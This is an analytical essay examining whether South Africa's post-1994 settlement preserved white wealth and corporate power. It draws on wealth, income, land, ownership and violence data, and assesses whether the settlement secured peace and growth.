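The elite-pact critique claims that after the change of government, white households stayed rich, large companies stayed in control, and inequality stayed high. These three did not move together, although people often quote a figure for one as proof of another. White South Africans are still much richer on average than other South Africans, though by a smaller margin than in 1994. The conglomerates of 1991 mostly broke up, while inequality across the whole population barely changed.

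### The concentration of wealth

South Africa keeps no register of what each person owns, so Chatterjee, Czajka and Gethin (2021), in *Wealth Inequality in South Africa, 1993-2017*, estimated it largely from what people earn. They began with the Reserve Bank's totals for household shares, pensions, houses and debts, then divided each total among individuals using income tax records for roughly the top 25 to 30 per cent of earners and household surveys for everyone else.

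For most assets, the researchers estimated ownership from the income the assets produced. For example, they assumed that a person who received 1 per cent of all dividends owned 1 per cent of all shares. They treated interest, rent and pension contributions in much the same way. People earn no income from the homes they live in, so they used surveys to estimate who owned housing.

By this method, the richest 10 per cent of South African adults owned 86 per cent of household wealth in 2017, compared with less than 55 per cent in France and Britain. The richest 1 per cent owned about 55 per cent. The top 0.01 per cent, some 3,500 people, owned about 15 per cent, slightly more than the poorest 90 per cent combined. The poorest half owed more than they owned.

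The share of wealth held by the top 10 per cent moved between 80 and 90 per cent from 1993 to 2017, with no lasting trend. It rose before 2008, largely because a mortgage boom left more households in debt, and then fell back. The share of the top 1 per cent may have risen by about three points, but this is much less certain because the tax records begin in 2010. For earlier years, researchers had to assume that surveys understated the wealth of the very rich by as much as they did later.

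The overall level is more secure, because the top 10 per cent would still have owned about 80 per cent of wealth even if the Reserve Bank had counted only half the true value of housing. The Herald's *SA’s top 10% hold 86% of wealth, report finds* (2025) gives the same 86 per cent from the World Inequality Report 2026, but that report comes from the same research network, so it is not an independent check.

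These estimates support the claim that wealth stayed concentrated. They cannot show whose wealth it was, because the tax records did not include race.

### Incomes and wealth by race

Stats SA's *Income & Expenditure Survey (IES) 2022/2023* (2025), the latest official survey, found that households headed by white people had an average income of R676,375 a year, compared with R417,431 for Indian households, R260,816 for coloured households and R143,632 for African households. White households therefore had about 4.7 times the average income of African ones. The gap per person is wider because African households tend to be larger.

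Two other studies have traced the gap per person since the end of apartheid. *An assessment of inequality estimates for the case of South Africa* (Shifa, Mabhena and colleagues, 2023) uses household surveys. *Racial Inequality and Redistribution in Post-Apartheid South Africa* (Czajka and Gethin, 2025) adds tax records and the national accounts to count income that surveys miss, such as profits that companies keep instead of paying out. These additions make the gap larger in every year.

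| White average as a multiple of the African average | 1993 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person in surveys (Shifa and colleagues) | 10 | 6 (2017) |
| Income per person before taxes and benefits, including company profits (Czajka and Gethin) | 15.7 | 9.3 (2019) |
| Income per person after all taxes and public spending (Czajka and Gethin) | about 8 | about 5.5 (2019) |
| Wealth per person (Czajka and Gethin) | 35 or 38 | 12 or 16 (2019) |

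The first two measures give different sizes for the gap, but in both it shrank by about 40 per cent. The wealth gap shrank more, with the white-to-African ratio falling from 35 to 12 in Czajka and Gethin's text and from 38 to 16 in one of their charts. Together with their population figures, these ratios imply that whites held about 86 per cent of the two groups' combined wealth in 1993 and between 52 and 59 per cent in 2019. Part of that fall is due to whites going from 13 to 7 per cent of the population.

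White people's average income before tax rose from about $45,000 to $62,000 a head in constant dollars, roughly the average for Denmark, although the poorer half of whites gained very little. In 2023, 73.2 per cent of white-headed households were in the top fifth by income, compared with 13.7 per cent of African-headed ones, according to Stats SA. The agency's head put white poverty at 1.4 per cent, according to EWN's *SA's poverty profile* (2025).

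The most recent survey may exaggerate how far the gap has closed. Stats SA's *South African Households Spend R3 Trillion Annually* reports that white households' real spending fell by 20.7 per cent between 2015 and 2023, but warns that the households surveyed may have under-reported their spending. The warning seems justified, since a table from the business site Daily Investor shows that white households' real income rose by about 4 per cent over the same years.

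African incomes rose by about 140 per cent on average between 1993 and 2019, from a very low base. The top tenth of Africans gained almost 200 per cent, while the poorer half gained only 40 or 50 per cent. Czajka and Gethin calculate that if the top tenth had gained no faster than the tenth below it, the racial income gap would have narrowed by 22 per cent instead of 41. In the early 1990s virtually everyone in the top 1 per cent of earners was white. By 2019 Africans made up 24 per cent of that group, and by the late 2010s they made up 44 per cent of the top 10 per cent.

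Economists describe this change by splitting total inequality into two parts. Inequality between racial groups is what would remain if everyone received the average income of their own group, and the rest is inequality within groups. Shifa and colleagues found that the between-group part fell from 55 per cent of income inequality in 1993 to 28.3 per cent in 2017. The result depends on the measure, and they also cite a World Bank estimate of about 41 per cent for consumption. The shrinking white share of the population also lowers the between-group part, even if average incomes do not change.

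Inequality within the four racial groups has not moved in one direction. *Trends in South African Income Distribution and Poverty*, an OECD study, found that it rose within all of them between 1993 and 2008. Politicsweb's *The real story of inequality in SA* cites official figures showing that the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), rose from 0.54 to 0.57 among Africans between 2006 and 2015. But a government minister quoted in Sunday Independent's *10.8 million South Africans still below food poverty line, Ntshavheni says* (2026) said that between 2011 and 2023 the coefficient fell among Africans and coloured people and rose among whites and Indians.

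For the country as a whole, Czajka and Gethin find that the top tenth received 67 per cent of pre-tax income in 1993, 75 per cent in 2007 and 69 per cent in 2019. Household spending also became more equal for a while. In *Closing inequality gaps by class stalls though improves by race* (2025), Makgetla reports that the poorest 60 per cent of households raised their share of spending from 16 per cent in 2005 to 24 per cent in 2014, after which their share stayed flat.

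So a large number of Africans joined the whites at the top, while the gap between top and bottom stayed about the same. Terreblanche's account of a bargain that provided for both the old rich and the new rich fits this pattern fairly well, but the simpler charge that whites kept the economy to themselves does not.

### Farmland and top jobs

The government's 2017 land audit found that whites owned 72 per cent of the farmland registered to individuals, Coloured people 15 per cent, Indians 5 per cent and Africans 4 per cent. Critics of the settlement often cite the 72 per cent figure as the white share of the country's land.

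Individuals held only about 39 per cent of private land, however. Most of the rest belonged to companies and trusts, and the audit could not establish the race of their owners or beneficiaries. White individuals' farms covered about 26.7 million hectares, or 22 per cent of the country. White control of farmland is certainly greater than that, because many white farmers hold their land through a family trust or a company. The audit also measured area rather than value, so a hectare of dry sheep country counted the same as a hectare of vineyard. It provided little information about the former homelands, where millions of Africans farm or live on land that the state or a trust owns on their behalf.

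Even with these limits, the African share is tiny for a group that makes up about four-fifths of the population. In 1994 the ANC planned to redistribute 30 per cent of white farmland. Most estimates put the share that the state had transferred or paid for by the late 2010s at between 8 and 10 per cent.

Senior jobs have changed hands faster than farms. According to the Department of Employment and Labour's *Employment and Labour on labour market structure remaining hierarchical*, whites held 57.1 per cent of top management posts in employers' 2025 reports, although they were 7.7 per cent of the workforce. Africans held 21.1 per cent, Indians 12.2 per cent and coloured people 6.4 per cent. In senior management, one level down, the white share was 44.1 per cent and the African share 31.5 per cent.

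The white share of top management had been 68.5 per cent in the commission's 2017 report (Town Press, *Employment Equity stats remain unchanged*, 2017) and 61.1 per cent in the 2024 returns (Parliament of South Africa, *Employment and Labour Committee concerned about progress achieved implementing employment equity*). Part of the latest fall may be artificial, because employers with fewer than 50 staff no longer have to report and the number of reports almost halved in a year. The figures also combine public and private employers, so the white share in private companies alone is presumably higher.

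### Who owns the stock exchange

Estimates of black ownership of the Johannesburg Stock Exchange range from 3 per cent to about half, and the people who quote them are mostly counting different things.

A study by the firm Alternative Prosperity for the Johannesburg Stock Exchange traced the ownership of the exchange's 100 largest companies at the end of 2013. It attributed 39 per cent to foreigners, 22 per cent to white South Africans and 23 per cent to black South Africans, a group that here includes coloured and Indian people. It could not assign the rest. Black South Africans held about 10 of their 23 percentage points directly, mostly through empowerment deals, and about 13 through pension funds and similar savings.

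President Jacob Zuma counted only direct holdings when he said in 2017 that black people owned only 10 per cent of the top companies. Including pensions raises the figure to 23 per cent. If foreign-owned and untraced shares are also left out, black people own 51 per cent of the shares that South Africans own. Lower figures, such as the 3 per cent that politicians used to quote, may count only companies that black shareholders control, or only shares that carry no debt.

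A teacher whose pension fund holds shares in a bank benefits when the bank does well, but cannot vote those shares or sell them. Direct holdings are therefore the better measure of corporate control, but a measure of wealth should include pensions. Even when pensions are included, whites owned about ten times as much per person as other South Africans.

Foreign companies complicate all these figures. Several of the most valuable companies on the exchange earn most of their money outside South Africa, so a rise in the price of a Chinese internet company or a London brewer could change measured black ownership even if no South African bought or sold anything.

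### What became of the conglomerates

The six groups that controlled 86.3 per cent of the exchange in January 1991 did not survive in that form.

| Group in 1991 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Anglo American | Sold most of its industrial companies, merged with its overseas arm and moved its main listing to London in 1999 |
| Sanlam | Broke up Gencor from 1993, and became a company owned by shareholders in 1998 |
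| SA Mutual (Old Mutual) | Became a company owned by shareholders and listed in London in 1999, then returned its main listing to Johannesburg in 2018 |
| Rembrandt | Had already put its foreign brands into a Swiss company in 1988; the Rupert family still controls both halves |
| Liberty | Passed from the Gordon family to Standard Bank in 1999 |
| Anglovaal | Split up in the late 1990s; its mining arm became part of a group led by the black businessman Patrice Motsepe |

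The groups had grown so broad partly because exchange controls and sanctions kept their profits inside the country. A mining house that could not invest abroad bought breweries, paper mills and car dealers at home. When these restrictions were lifted, foreign investors preferred companies that did one thing, and the shares of sprawling groups tended to trade for less than the value of their parts. Breaking up the groups therefore made money for existing shareholders. This required no pressure from the ANC, although the unions' calls for action against monopolies gave companies another reason to split up.

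Gencor's metals business, Billiton, listed in London in 1997, and South African Breweries, Old Mutual and Anglo American followed in 1999. The companies argued that they could borrow and raise capital more cheaply there. The move also gave their South African shareholders shares in an international company instead of a Johannesburg one, which a future South African government would find harder to tax or nationalise. The mines stayed in South Africa, under its law, but dividends increasingly went to owners abroad.

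Changes in ownership since 1994 complicate the claim that large companies stayed in control. The Oppenheimers, the family at the centre of Terreblanche's account, became minority shareholders in a London company and agreed in 2011 to sell their stake in De Beers, the diamond group. Ownership has passed largely to pension funds and foreign investors. However, four of the five largest banks today descend directly from the leading banks of 1991, and a small number of firms dominate many other industries. Most of the families and groups said to have made the pact lost their position, although large companies as a class kept theirs.

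### How empowerment deals worked

Black economic empowerment was meant to change who owned these companies. Few black South Africans had the capital to buy a large block of shares, so the companies and their banks arranged loans for them.

In a typical deal, a company sold 10 to 25 per cent of its shares, often at a discount, to an investment vehicle set up for black partners. The partners put in little or no money of their own. A bank or the company itself lent the vehicle the purchase price, with the shares as security. The vehicle used the dividends from the shares to pay interest, and the partners usually had to wait some years before they could sell.

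Suppose the vehicle borrows R100 million at 10 per cent interest and buys shares that pay dividends of 3 per cent. In the first year it owes R10 million in interest and receives R3 million in dividends, so its debt grows to R107 million. The partners gain only if the share price rises by more than 7 per cent a year. If it rises by 12 per cent a year, after ten years the shares are worth about R311 million and the debt is about R183 million, so the partners have gained R128 million without investing any money of their own. If it rises by only 4 per cent a year, the debt exceeds the value of the shares by about R56 million and the partners gain nothing.

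In 1998, a financial crisis that had started in Asia pushed South African share prices down and interest rates above 20 per cent, and lenders took back the shares in many of the first deals. Sasol Inzalo, a scheme that the fuel company Sasol opened to its staff and the black public in 2008, ended ten years later with shares worth too little to cover its debts.

The people who did best were few and often well connected. Cyril Ramaphosa, who had led the ANC's negotiators and chaired the Constitutional Assembly, went into business in 1996 with New African Investments and became very rich. Tokyo Sexwale, the ANC premier of the province around Johannesburg, left office in 1998 and built a mining and energy group. Patrice Motsepe, a lawyer, started by buying worn-out gold shafts from Anglo American's gold company and paying for them out of later profits. This took some skill at mining as well as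 connections. A 2003 law and detailed rules in 2007 then pushed companies to include workers and community trusts as shareholders, and to earn points for training and for buying from black suppliers. Companies needed these points to get state contracts or licences.

Moeletsi Mbeki is right that the partners got their stakes at almost no cost, but they could not know for years whether those stakes would be worth anything. This made the deals a rather poor bribe, though they may have been better at aligning interests. When a share price falls by a fifth, an ordinary shareholder loses a fifth of his money, but a partner who has borrowed nearly the whole price can lose everything. Black partners therefore had an even stronger reason than white shareholders to oppose nationalisation, heavy company taxes or anything else that might bring share prices down.

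That supports Kasrils's account, in which a new class gained its stake in the existing economy after the political settlement. It gives less support to the idea that business used these deals to buy the ANC's policies, because most of the large deals came after Mandela had dropped nationalisation, and many came after GEAR.

### What the majority gained

In 1993, 23.5 per cent of households received a government grant. By 2014, 68 per cent did, according to *Taking stock of South African income inequality* (Leibbrandt, Ranchhod and Green, 2018). The largest grants go to older people and to those who care for poor children. About 18 million people now receive a grant. Leibbrandt and colleagues estimate that between 1993 and 2008 the grants almost exactly offset a rise in inequality that changes in jobs and wages would otherwise have caused.

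Poverty fell too. Stats SA's *Poverty Trends in South Africa* (2025) uses three lines, in 2023 prices:

| Poverty line, per person per month | Below it in 2006 | Below it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| R777 (enough for food only) | 27.4% | 17.6% |
| R1,300 | 57.5% | 37.9% |
| R2,635 | 78.7% | 66.7% |

By the middle poverty line, 23.2 million people were still poor in 2023, and 93.6 per cent of them were African. The comparison begins in 2006, so it does not cover the first twelve years of majority rule, when the poorest half of the population lost ground in Czajka and Gethin's figures for pre-tax income.

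Public services improved from the start. Shifa and colleagues cite a study of inequality in what households had, including piped water, electricity, fridges and cars. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.47 in 1993 to 0.29 in 2008. Stats SA reports that access to improved sanitation rose from 68.9 to 80.7 per cent between 2011 and 2022, and access to clean water rose from 85.1 to 88.5 per cent.

The black middle class is harder to measure. SAnews' *Black middle class expands over 30 years of democracy* (2026), from the government's news service, reports that the number of black South Africans earning more than R22,000 a month quadrupled between 2012 and 2024, to over 7 million. If that threshold was not adjusted for inflation, ordinary pay rises would have moved many people above it. The article also reports that 41 per cent of black households earn more than R75,000 a month, which cannot be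 right when the average African household earns about R12,000. It probably means that 41 per cent of the households earning that much are black. The changing make-up of the top tenth confirms that the black middle class has grown, but Leibbrandt and colleagues warn that many people in the middle could easily fall back into poverty.

Czajka and Gethin also estimated who pays for these grants and public services by subtracting the taxes each group pays from what it receives. In 2019 whites paid more than they received, by 12.3 per cent of national income. Terreblanche's wealth tax, at perhaps half a per cent of GDP, is very small by comparison. But the estimate values schools and clinics at what they cost, so it overstates the benefit where the teaching or treatment is bad.

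Whites were already contributing 13.4 per cent of national income in 1993, before the ANC took office. Their contribution grew from about 21 to 30 per cent of their pre-tax income because their share of all income had fallen. But the net transfer to the poorer nine-tenths of Africans rose from 12.7 to 19 per cent of national income, and the top tenth of Africans paid for most of the increase. In 1993 this top tenth had received slightly more than it paid. By 2019 it was contributing 6.5 per cent of national income, which made the new elite that critics accuse of selling out the poor one of the main sources of money for them.

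### Why persistence does not prove a pact

Either a pact to protect white households or ordinary property law would explain why they stayed rich. A family whose investments earn 5 per cent a year above inflation, and who spend half of that, will double their real wealth in about 28 years without special treatment. The property clause, which was public, was enough to allow this. In the United States, white wealth per head was 23 times black wealth in the 1870s, soon after slavery ended, and still about six times in 2019, so the South African gap has closed quickly by that standard.

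Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that inheritance matters a great deal, because wealth is as concentrated among people under 40 as among older people. Very unequal pay could produce the same pattern, but if they are right, much of today's distribution of wealth reflects who owned what before 1994.

Income inequality has a different main cause. Leibbrandt and colleagues attribute 84 to 90 per cent of it to earnings from work. Köhler (2025), in *A Paradox of Progress*, points to the many people without jobs and the very unequal pay among workers, even though racial gaps in education have narrowed. Apartheid's schools and a growing demand for graduates could have produced these conditions under almost any settlement. Critics can answer that GEAR and the tariff cuts destroyed jobs, but they would then need to show that other policies would have created more.

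Tax records offer a slightly better test, because Terreblanche claimed that the bargain capped taxes. Czajka and Gethin's figures, which exclude municipal rates and charges, show taxes at 26 per cent of national income in 1993 and about 27 per cent in 2004. Taxes then jumped to 32 per cent by 2007, fell to about 28 per cent by 2010 and did not return to 32 per cent until 2015. (National income is smaller than GDP, so these percentages are not directly comparable with Terreblanche's 25 or 26.) The flat first decade is consistent with the ANC having promised restraint, but also with it having feared investors. Whichever it was, taxes later rose, at first partly because of a boom in company profits, with personal income tax contributing most to the later rise.

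## Did the settlement bring peace and growth?

Defenders of the settlement claim that it prevented a war and let the economy recover, and that these gains justified leaving existing wealth in place. They seldom claim that it made South Africans equal. The record mostly supports them on political violence, but it supports them on growth for about fifteen years at best.

### Deaths before and after April 1994

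Two organisations counted political deaths. The Human Rights Committee (HRC) was a monitoring group that grew out of the anti-apartheid movement. The South African Institute of Race Relations (SAIRR) is a liberal research body that has published surveys of the country since the 1930s.

| Period | HRC | SAIRR |
|---|---|---|
| July 1990–June 1993 | about 3,100 a year | – |
| 1993 | 4,364 | – |
| 1994 | 2,687 (1,631 of them by the end of April) | 2,367 |
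| 1995 | 1,195 | 1,044 |
| 1996 | about 1,000 | 683 (to November) |
| 1997 | 1,228 (to November) | 425 (to November) |
| 1998 | – | 322 (to November) |

South African History Online's *A Crime Against Humanity*, which draws on the HRC's monthly reports, puts the toll from mid-1990 to the election at 14,000 dead and 22,000 injured. The HRC recorded an abrupt fall in deaths, from 487 in April 1994 to 195 in May.

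The two counts diverge after 1995, probably because the HRC included killings that were only partly political, such as those in wars between minibus-taxi operators, clashes among mineworkers and a feud over stolen livestock in the Transkei. South African History Online reports that, without these killings, the monthly average fell from 452 in the ten months up to the election to 42 in 1996.

If political deaths had continued at their average 1990–1993 rate, about 1,900 more people would have died in 1995 than did. At the rate of the last ten months before the election, about 4,300 more would have died. Both estimates make the settlement look better than it should, because violence had risen sharply once the talks began. The SAIRR counted about 1,400 political deaths in 1989, and deaths were only a quarter below that level in 1995, though about two-thirds below it in 1997.

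Peace came last to KwaZulu-Natal, the mainly Zulu-speaking province on the east coast, which had 89 per cent of the political deaths of 1995, excluding taxi, livestock and mine killings. Carver (1996), in *Kwazulu-Natal*, put the number displaced there at about 500,000. Taylor (2002), in *Justice Denied*, reconstructs one of the worst attacks. On Christmas Day 1995, more than 600 Inkatha supporters surrounded Shobashobane, a rural ward that backed the ANC, killed 19 people and burned about 90 huts. Police intelligence had warned of the attack for weeks, but the national command had withdrawn the nearby public-order unit ten days before it.

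By the 2000s political killing had become rare and selective. Bruce (2013), in *A Provincial Concern?*, found about 120 cases nationwide between 2003 and 2013. Close to 90 per cent were in KwaZulu-Natal, and many were assassinations arising from local rivalries. His definition excludes the 34 striking platinum miners whom police shot dead at Marikana in August 2012. The study also predates July 2021, when more than 350 people died in riots and looting after a court jailed Jacob Zuma. Marikana began as a dispute over pay, and poverty helped the 2021 riots spread, though neither episode was a return to the violence of the early 1990s.

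Ordinary crime hardly changed. Police recorded 25,782 murders in 1996 and 24,588 in 1997 (Sidiropoulos, Jeffery and colleagues, 1998, *South Africa Survey 1997/98*). Even on the HRC's broad count, political deaths were about 4 per cent of the 1996 total, so for most South Africans the end of political violence removed a small part of the risk of being killed.

### Who was fighting

Most of the dead were black South Africans, and most died in fighting between ANC and Inkatha supporters. Human Rights Watch attributed more than 2,000 deaths to that conflict in 1991 alone. The conflict began in the 1980s as a struggle for territory in Natal between young ANC-aligned activists and the chiefs who supported Inkatha. The fighting spread to the townships and workers' hostels around Johannesburg after Inkatha became a national party in July 1990.

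The state helped Inkatha against the ANC. In 1986 the army trained 206 Inkatha members in the Caprivi Strip, in what is now Namibia, and some of them later worked as hit squads from KwaZulu police stations. Eugene de Kock, a police commander, supplied Inkatha with several tonnes of weapons, including rocket launchers. Taylor writes that the government ended its covert operations against the ANC late in 1992, but that renegade officers kept the supplies going. The ANC had suspended its armed struggle, but its armed wing, Umkhonto we Sizwe (MK), kept arming township "self-defence units" until the election. The security forces also killed people directly. The final report of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC) cites an HRC estimate that they killed 518 people between July 1991 and June 1993, mostly while policing crowds.

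White extremists caused much fear but few of the political deaths. In the ten months before the election, they carried out 172 attacks, including 85 bombings, and killed 48 people, about 1 per cent of the 4,608 political deaths in that period.

### How close a wider war came

A civil war between the state and the ANC would have been very one-sided. The U.S. Department of State (1995) put the army at 65,000 and the police at 120,000. MK claimed about 22,000 members when the forces merged, but Taylor puts the real figure closer to 9,000, with members of the self-defence units making up much of the difference. The greater danger was that the army might split or refuse to serve a black government.

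The white right tried to bring that about. Constand Viljoen, a retired chief of the defence force, led an alliance that wanted a separate Afrikaner state and said he could raise tens of thousands of men, many of them farmers with military training. The alliance was tested in March 1994 in Bophuthatswana, a nominally independent homeland whose ruler, Lucas Mangope, had banned election campaigning. When residents rose against him, some 1,500 armed right-wingers, many of them undisciplined, arrived to help him. A Bophuthatswana policeman shot some of them dead in front of television cameras. The regular army then restored order on the instructions of the multiparty transitional council, and Mangope fell. Viljoen registered a party for the election, and it won nine seats.

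Once the army had obeyed orders against Mangope and his white allies, a war started by the white right was unlikely. Nobody could have been so confident of that in 1992 or 1993, when Viljoen still had many friends among serving officers and the talks had already collapsed once.

Inkatha was the more serious threat by then. Its chief negotiator had threatened civil war if the election went ahead without the party. In late 1993 and early 1994, Inkatha gave military training to as many as 8,000 men. About 1,000 people died in KwaZulu-Natal in the three months before the vote, and Inkatha agreed to take part only on 19 April, eight days before polling began. Had it stayed out, the new government would probably have had to impose its authority on the province by force. A regional war lasting years seems to have been a real possibility, and more likely than the national race war that many people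 feared.

### Whether peace needed the economic terms

A critic can accept all this and still deny that peace required leaving the economy alone. The people who could have started a war wanted fairly specific things, few of which concerned companies or taxes.

| Who could have fought | What they wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, police and officials | Jobs, pensions, protection from prosecution | Job and pension guarantees, and a promise of amnesty |
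| The National Party | A share in government | Five years of guaranteed cabinet seats, of which it used two |
| The white right | An Afrikaner state | A constitutional principle on self-determination and a council to study the idea |
| Inkatha | Strong provinces and a position for the Zulu king | Provincial powers, recognition of the monarchy and cabinet seats |
| Armed youths on both sides | Work, status and safety | For some, a place in the new army or police |

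Two of the demands did involve property. The farmers among Viljoen's followers might have fought to keep their land. And just before the election, the outgoing KwaZulu legislature placed about 2.8 million hectares of land in a trust under the Zulu king, with De Klerk's assent. It is still disputed whether this was done partly to secure Inkatha's participation. If it was, the clearest economic concession made for peace went to a black monarch. The property clause was therefore arguably one of the terms of peace, at least as it applied to farms and homes.

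That case is much harder to make for the independent Reserve Bank, the lower company tax, the tariff cuts or GEAR. Political deaths fell by 60 per cent between April and May 1994, a month in which the government changed no important economic policy. By the time Trevor Manuel announced GEAR in June 1996, the monthly toll was less than a tenth of its pre-election level, again excluding taxi, livestock and mine killings. The groups still fighting in 1995 were Inkatha and ANC militias, whose members owned very little. This weakens the argument defenders could make that armed groups stayed quiet because they trusted the ANC to be moderate.

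The fate of those militiamen is better evidence of what peace required. About 3,000 of Inkatha's trained men joined the army or police, and several thousand from the ANC's self-defence units entered the army by registering as MK soldiers. Thousands more got nothing. The money intended to help them was stolen, their more capable commanders left for official posts, and many of the men drifted into protection rackets, taxi wars and hired killing. Taylor traces much of the violence after 1994 to them. KwaZulu-Natal needed more spending on jobs for former fighters, roughly the opposite of the austerity that followed.

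Business helped to keep the peace. Hirsch and Levy (2017), in *Elaborate Scaffolding, Weak Foundations*, credit its leaders with helping to break deadlocks in the negotiations, and the ANC would presumably have lost that help if it had insisted on taking their companies. But when Levy, Hirsch and Woolard (2014), in *South Africa's evolving political settlement in comparative perspective*, explain why the ANC put radical reform aside, they point out that white South Africans had a near-monopoly of professional and managerial skills and that foreign investors could move their money elsewhere. They do not mention a threat of war from the owners. The reasons they give are reasons to fear a recession, and though these may have been good reasons, they have to be judged by what the economy did afterwards.

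### Growth, investment and jobs since 1994

Output began to grow as soon as the country had an elected government, after a decade of falling income per head. The table gives rough averages. Growth per person is total growth minus population growth of about 1.5 per cent a year.

| Period | GDP growth a year | Growth per person a year | Total investment, share of GDP | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
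| 1994–2003 | 3% | 1.5% | about 16% | above 32% in 2002 |
| 2004–2008 | 5% | 3.5% | above 20% by the end | 21% in 2008 |
| 2009–2014 | just under 2% | close to zero | around 20% | about 25% in 2014 |
| 2015–2024 | under 1% | slightly below zero | down to about 15% | above 32% in 2024 |

GDP per person rose by about a third between 1994 and 2008, but was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2008. Unemployment is back where it was in 2002, and nobody knows exactly how that compares with 1994. Hirsch and Levy say that close to 30 per cent of the workforce could not find jobs in 1994. The U.S. Department of State reported 46 per cent unemployment in the formal sector, a figure that seems to include people working informally.

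Private investment is the most awkward figure for defenders of economic continuity, because the point of reassuring owners was to get them to invest. According to Hirsch and Levy, private investment had fallen from 30 per cent of GDP in 1976 to 10 per cent in 1993. For the next twenty years it stayed mostly between 10 and 15 per cent, and even at the height of a boom in 2008 it reached only 16 per cent. Owners stopped withdrawing, which helped, but they never came close to investing as they had under apartheid in the 1960s. Many of the largest firms expanded abroad instead.

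Hirsch and Levy also find that income per person grew more slowly in South Africa between 1990 and 2013 than in the other middle-income countries they compare it with. South African manufacturing fell from nearly 24 per cent of GDP in 1990 to 13 per cent in 2014, a much steeper drop than in Turkey, Egypt or Mexico. Manufactured goods made up about one and a half times as large a share of merchandise exports in Turkey as in South Africa, and high-technology goods made up nine times as large a share of manufactured exports in Malaysia as in South Africa.

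How poor South Africa's growth looks depends on the comparison, though. Turkey and Malaysia have roughly doubled their income per person since 1994. Mexico, which had no racial settlement and borders the world's largest market, has grown about as slowly as South Africa. Zimbabwe, whose government began seizing white-owned farms in 2000, lost about half its output in the following decade. South Africa's growth has been poor, but not so unusual that only the settlement could explain it.

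### What GEAR promised

GEAR contained year-by-year projections, so its results are easier to judge than those of most economic strategies.

| | GEAR's projection for 1996–2000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 4.2% a year on average, reaching 6.1% in 2000 | about 2.8% a year, and 4.2% in 2000 |
| Jobs | 1.35 million new jobs, 409,000 of them in 2000 | Formal employment outside farming fell by several hundred thousand |
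| Private investment | Real growth of 11.7% a year on average | Far less, with little change in its share of GDP |
| Budget deficit | 3% of GDP by 2000 | about 2% |

The government cut the deficit by more than it had planned, which it could do directly, but missed the targets that depended on investors. In theory, a smaller deficit would lower interest rates and convince companies that the government was responsible, so they would invest and hire. Interest rates rose instead, and the Asian financial crisis of 1998 drove them higher still. The crisis was bad luck, but the strategy was always vulnerable to such shocks because it relied on the confidence of foreign investors while beginning to relax the controls on their money.

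The recorded losses of formal jobs probably overstate the damage to employment, because some workers moved to subcontractors and informal businesses that the official survey of firms did not cover. Even the highest count is far below 1.35 million new formal jobs.

### The boom of 2004–2008

Supporters of GEAR say its benefits came late. By 2004 debt and inflation were low, the government could afford to spend more, and growth rose to about 5 per cent. Unemployment fell by 11 percentage points in six years, the largest fall since 1994.

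Hirsch and Levy give some credit to confidence, the end of sanctions and a growing middle class. They also name two causes that had little to do with the government's policies: a worldwide rise in commodity prices as China industrialised, and a surge of borrowing by South African consumers. Other exporters of raw materials, including Brazil and Russia, boomed in the same years under quite different policies. GEAR's clearest contribution came when the global financial crisis arrived in 2008. Government debt was only about a quarter of GDP, so the state could borrow to soften the recession. The state kept borrowing afterwards, and by 2024 its debt was about three-quarters of GDP.

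The boom also weakens the claim that the settlement made growth impossible. The economy created jobs quickly between 2004 and 2008, when the property clause, the independent Reserve Bank and the overseas head offices were all in place. But this job growth depended on unusually high world prices, and the gains did not last.

### Why growth stopped

Terreblanche and Bond trace the causes to the bargains of the 1990s. *The Political Economy of South Africa*, an online textbook, makes a recent version of this argument. After the conglomerates moved their main listings abroad, they ran their South African businesses for dividends and stayed highly profitable while investing little. Tariff cuts exposed factories that had survived on protection. Employment in gold mining fell from over 400,000 to under 100,000, although the textbook acknowledges that the ore was also running out.

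If the critics are right, the damage should have appeared within a few years of the decisions they blame, and much of it did. Manufacturing shrank, formal employment fell and unemployment passed 32 per cent in 2002. The critique explains later years less well. The economy grew by more than 5 per cent in 2006 and by less than 1 per cent in 2016, but the constitution and the Reserve Bank's mandate were much the same in both years, so they cannot explain the slowdown by themselves. The critics' best reply is that foreign money and consumer credit hid the economy's weakness for a few years, which Hirsch and Levy's own account of the boom partly supports.

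Hirsch and Levy put more weight on weak competition and mistrust. The 1998 Competition Act left dominant firms intact. Big business and the unions, the two best-organised groups, negotiated labour rules that suited large, profitable companies. The minister of labour then extended sectoral wage agreements to smaller firms that had not been party to them. Small businesses and the unemployed had almost no say. (Hirsch led the government's team in one chamber of the council where this bargaining took place, and admits this may affect his objectivity.) The way GEAR was adopted had also damaged trust between the government and its allies, and the government and business had never trusted each other much. A 2003 review by the presidency concluded that the country lacked the trust between political and economic leaders that high investment requires.

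This explanation predicts low investment in both good and bad years, and a gradual decline as trust wears away. It fits the investment record better than any other explanation. But it does not predict a sudden drop after 2008, and most of the quarrels that Hirsch and Levy describe were already several years old when the boom began.

Harvard University's Growth Lab, in *Growth Through Inclusion in South Africa* (2023), blames weak growth on the state's declining ability to do its job and on the exclusion of people who live far from work in former homelands and distant townships. The report describes public institutions that could no longer keep the power on, the trains running or the towns supplied with water, because of political gridlock, patronage and too many competing goals. Electricity is the clearest case. The government warned in a 1998 policy paper that the country would run short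 of generating capacity by about 2007, but it stopped Eskom, the state power company, from building new stations until 2004 because it hoped private investors would build them. National blackouts began in late 2007 and early 2008. Levy and colleagues write in their 2021 study that well-connected factions systematically looted state companies after 2009. By 2023 Eskom was cutting off customers on almost every day of the year, and the worst of the shortages ended only in 2024–2025.

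The timing of the stagnation supports this third account. Growth weakened as the blackouts and looting began and was lowest when they were at their worst. Falling commodity prices after 2011 and the pandemic of 2020 contributed, but other commodity exporters recovered better. The Growth Lab's explanation cannot account for the unemployment of 2002, when more than 32 per cent of the workforce was unemployed even though electricity was cheap and plentiful. South Africa seems to have had two problems. Low private investment and mass unemployment go back to apartheid and the 1990s, while a failing state caused most of the fall in income per person after about 2014.

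The two problems may share a cause. Hirsch and Levy point out that the unions, angry about GEAR and opposed to privatisation, forced the government to abandon private investment in electricity and ports. The Treasury would not pay for new power stations either, so for years nobody built any. The unions and the Communist Party then backed Zuma against Thabo Mbeki in 2007, partly because they felt Mbeki had shut them out of economic policy. Zuma won, and the looting followed. Levy and colleagues see a broader loss of patience, as their tunnel analogy predicts, which political opportunists then exploited.

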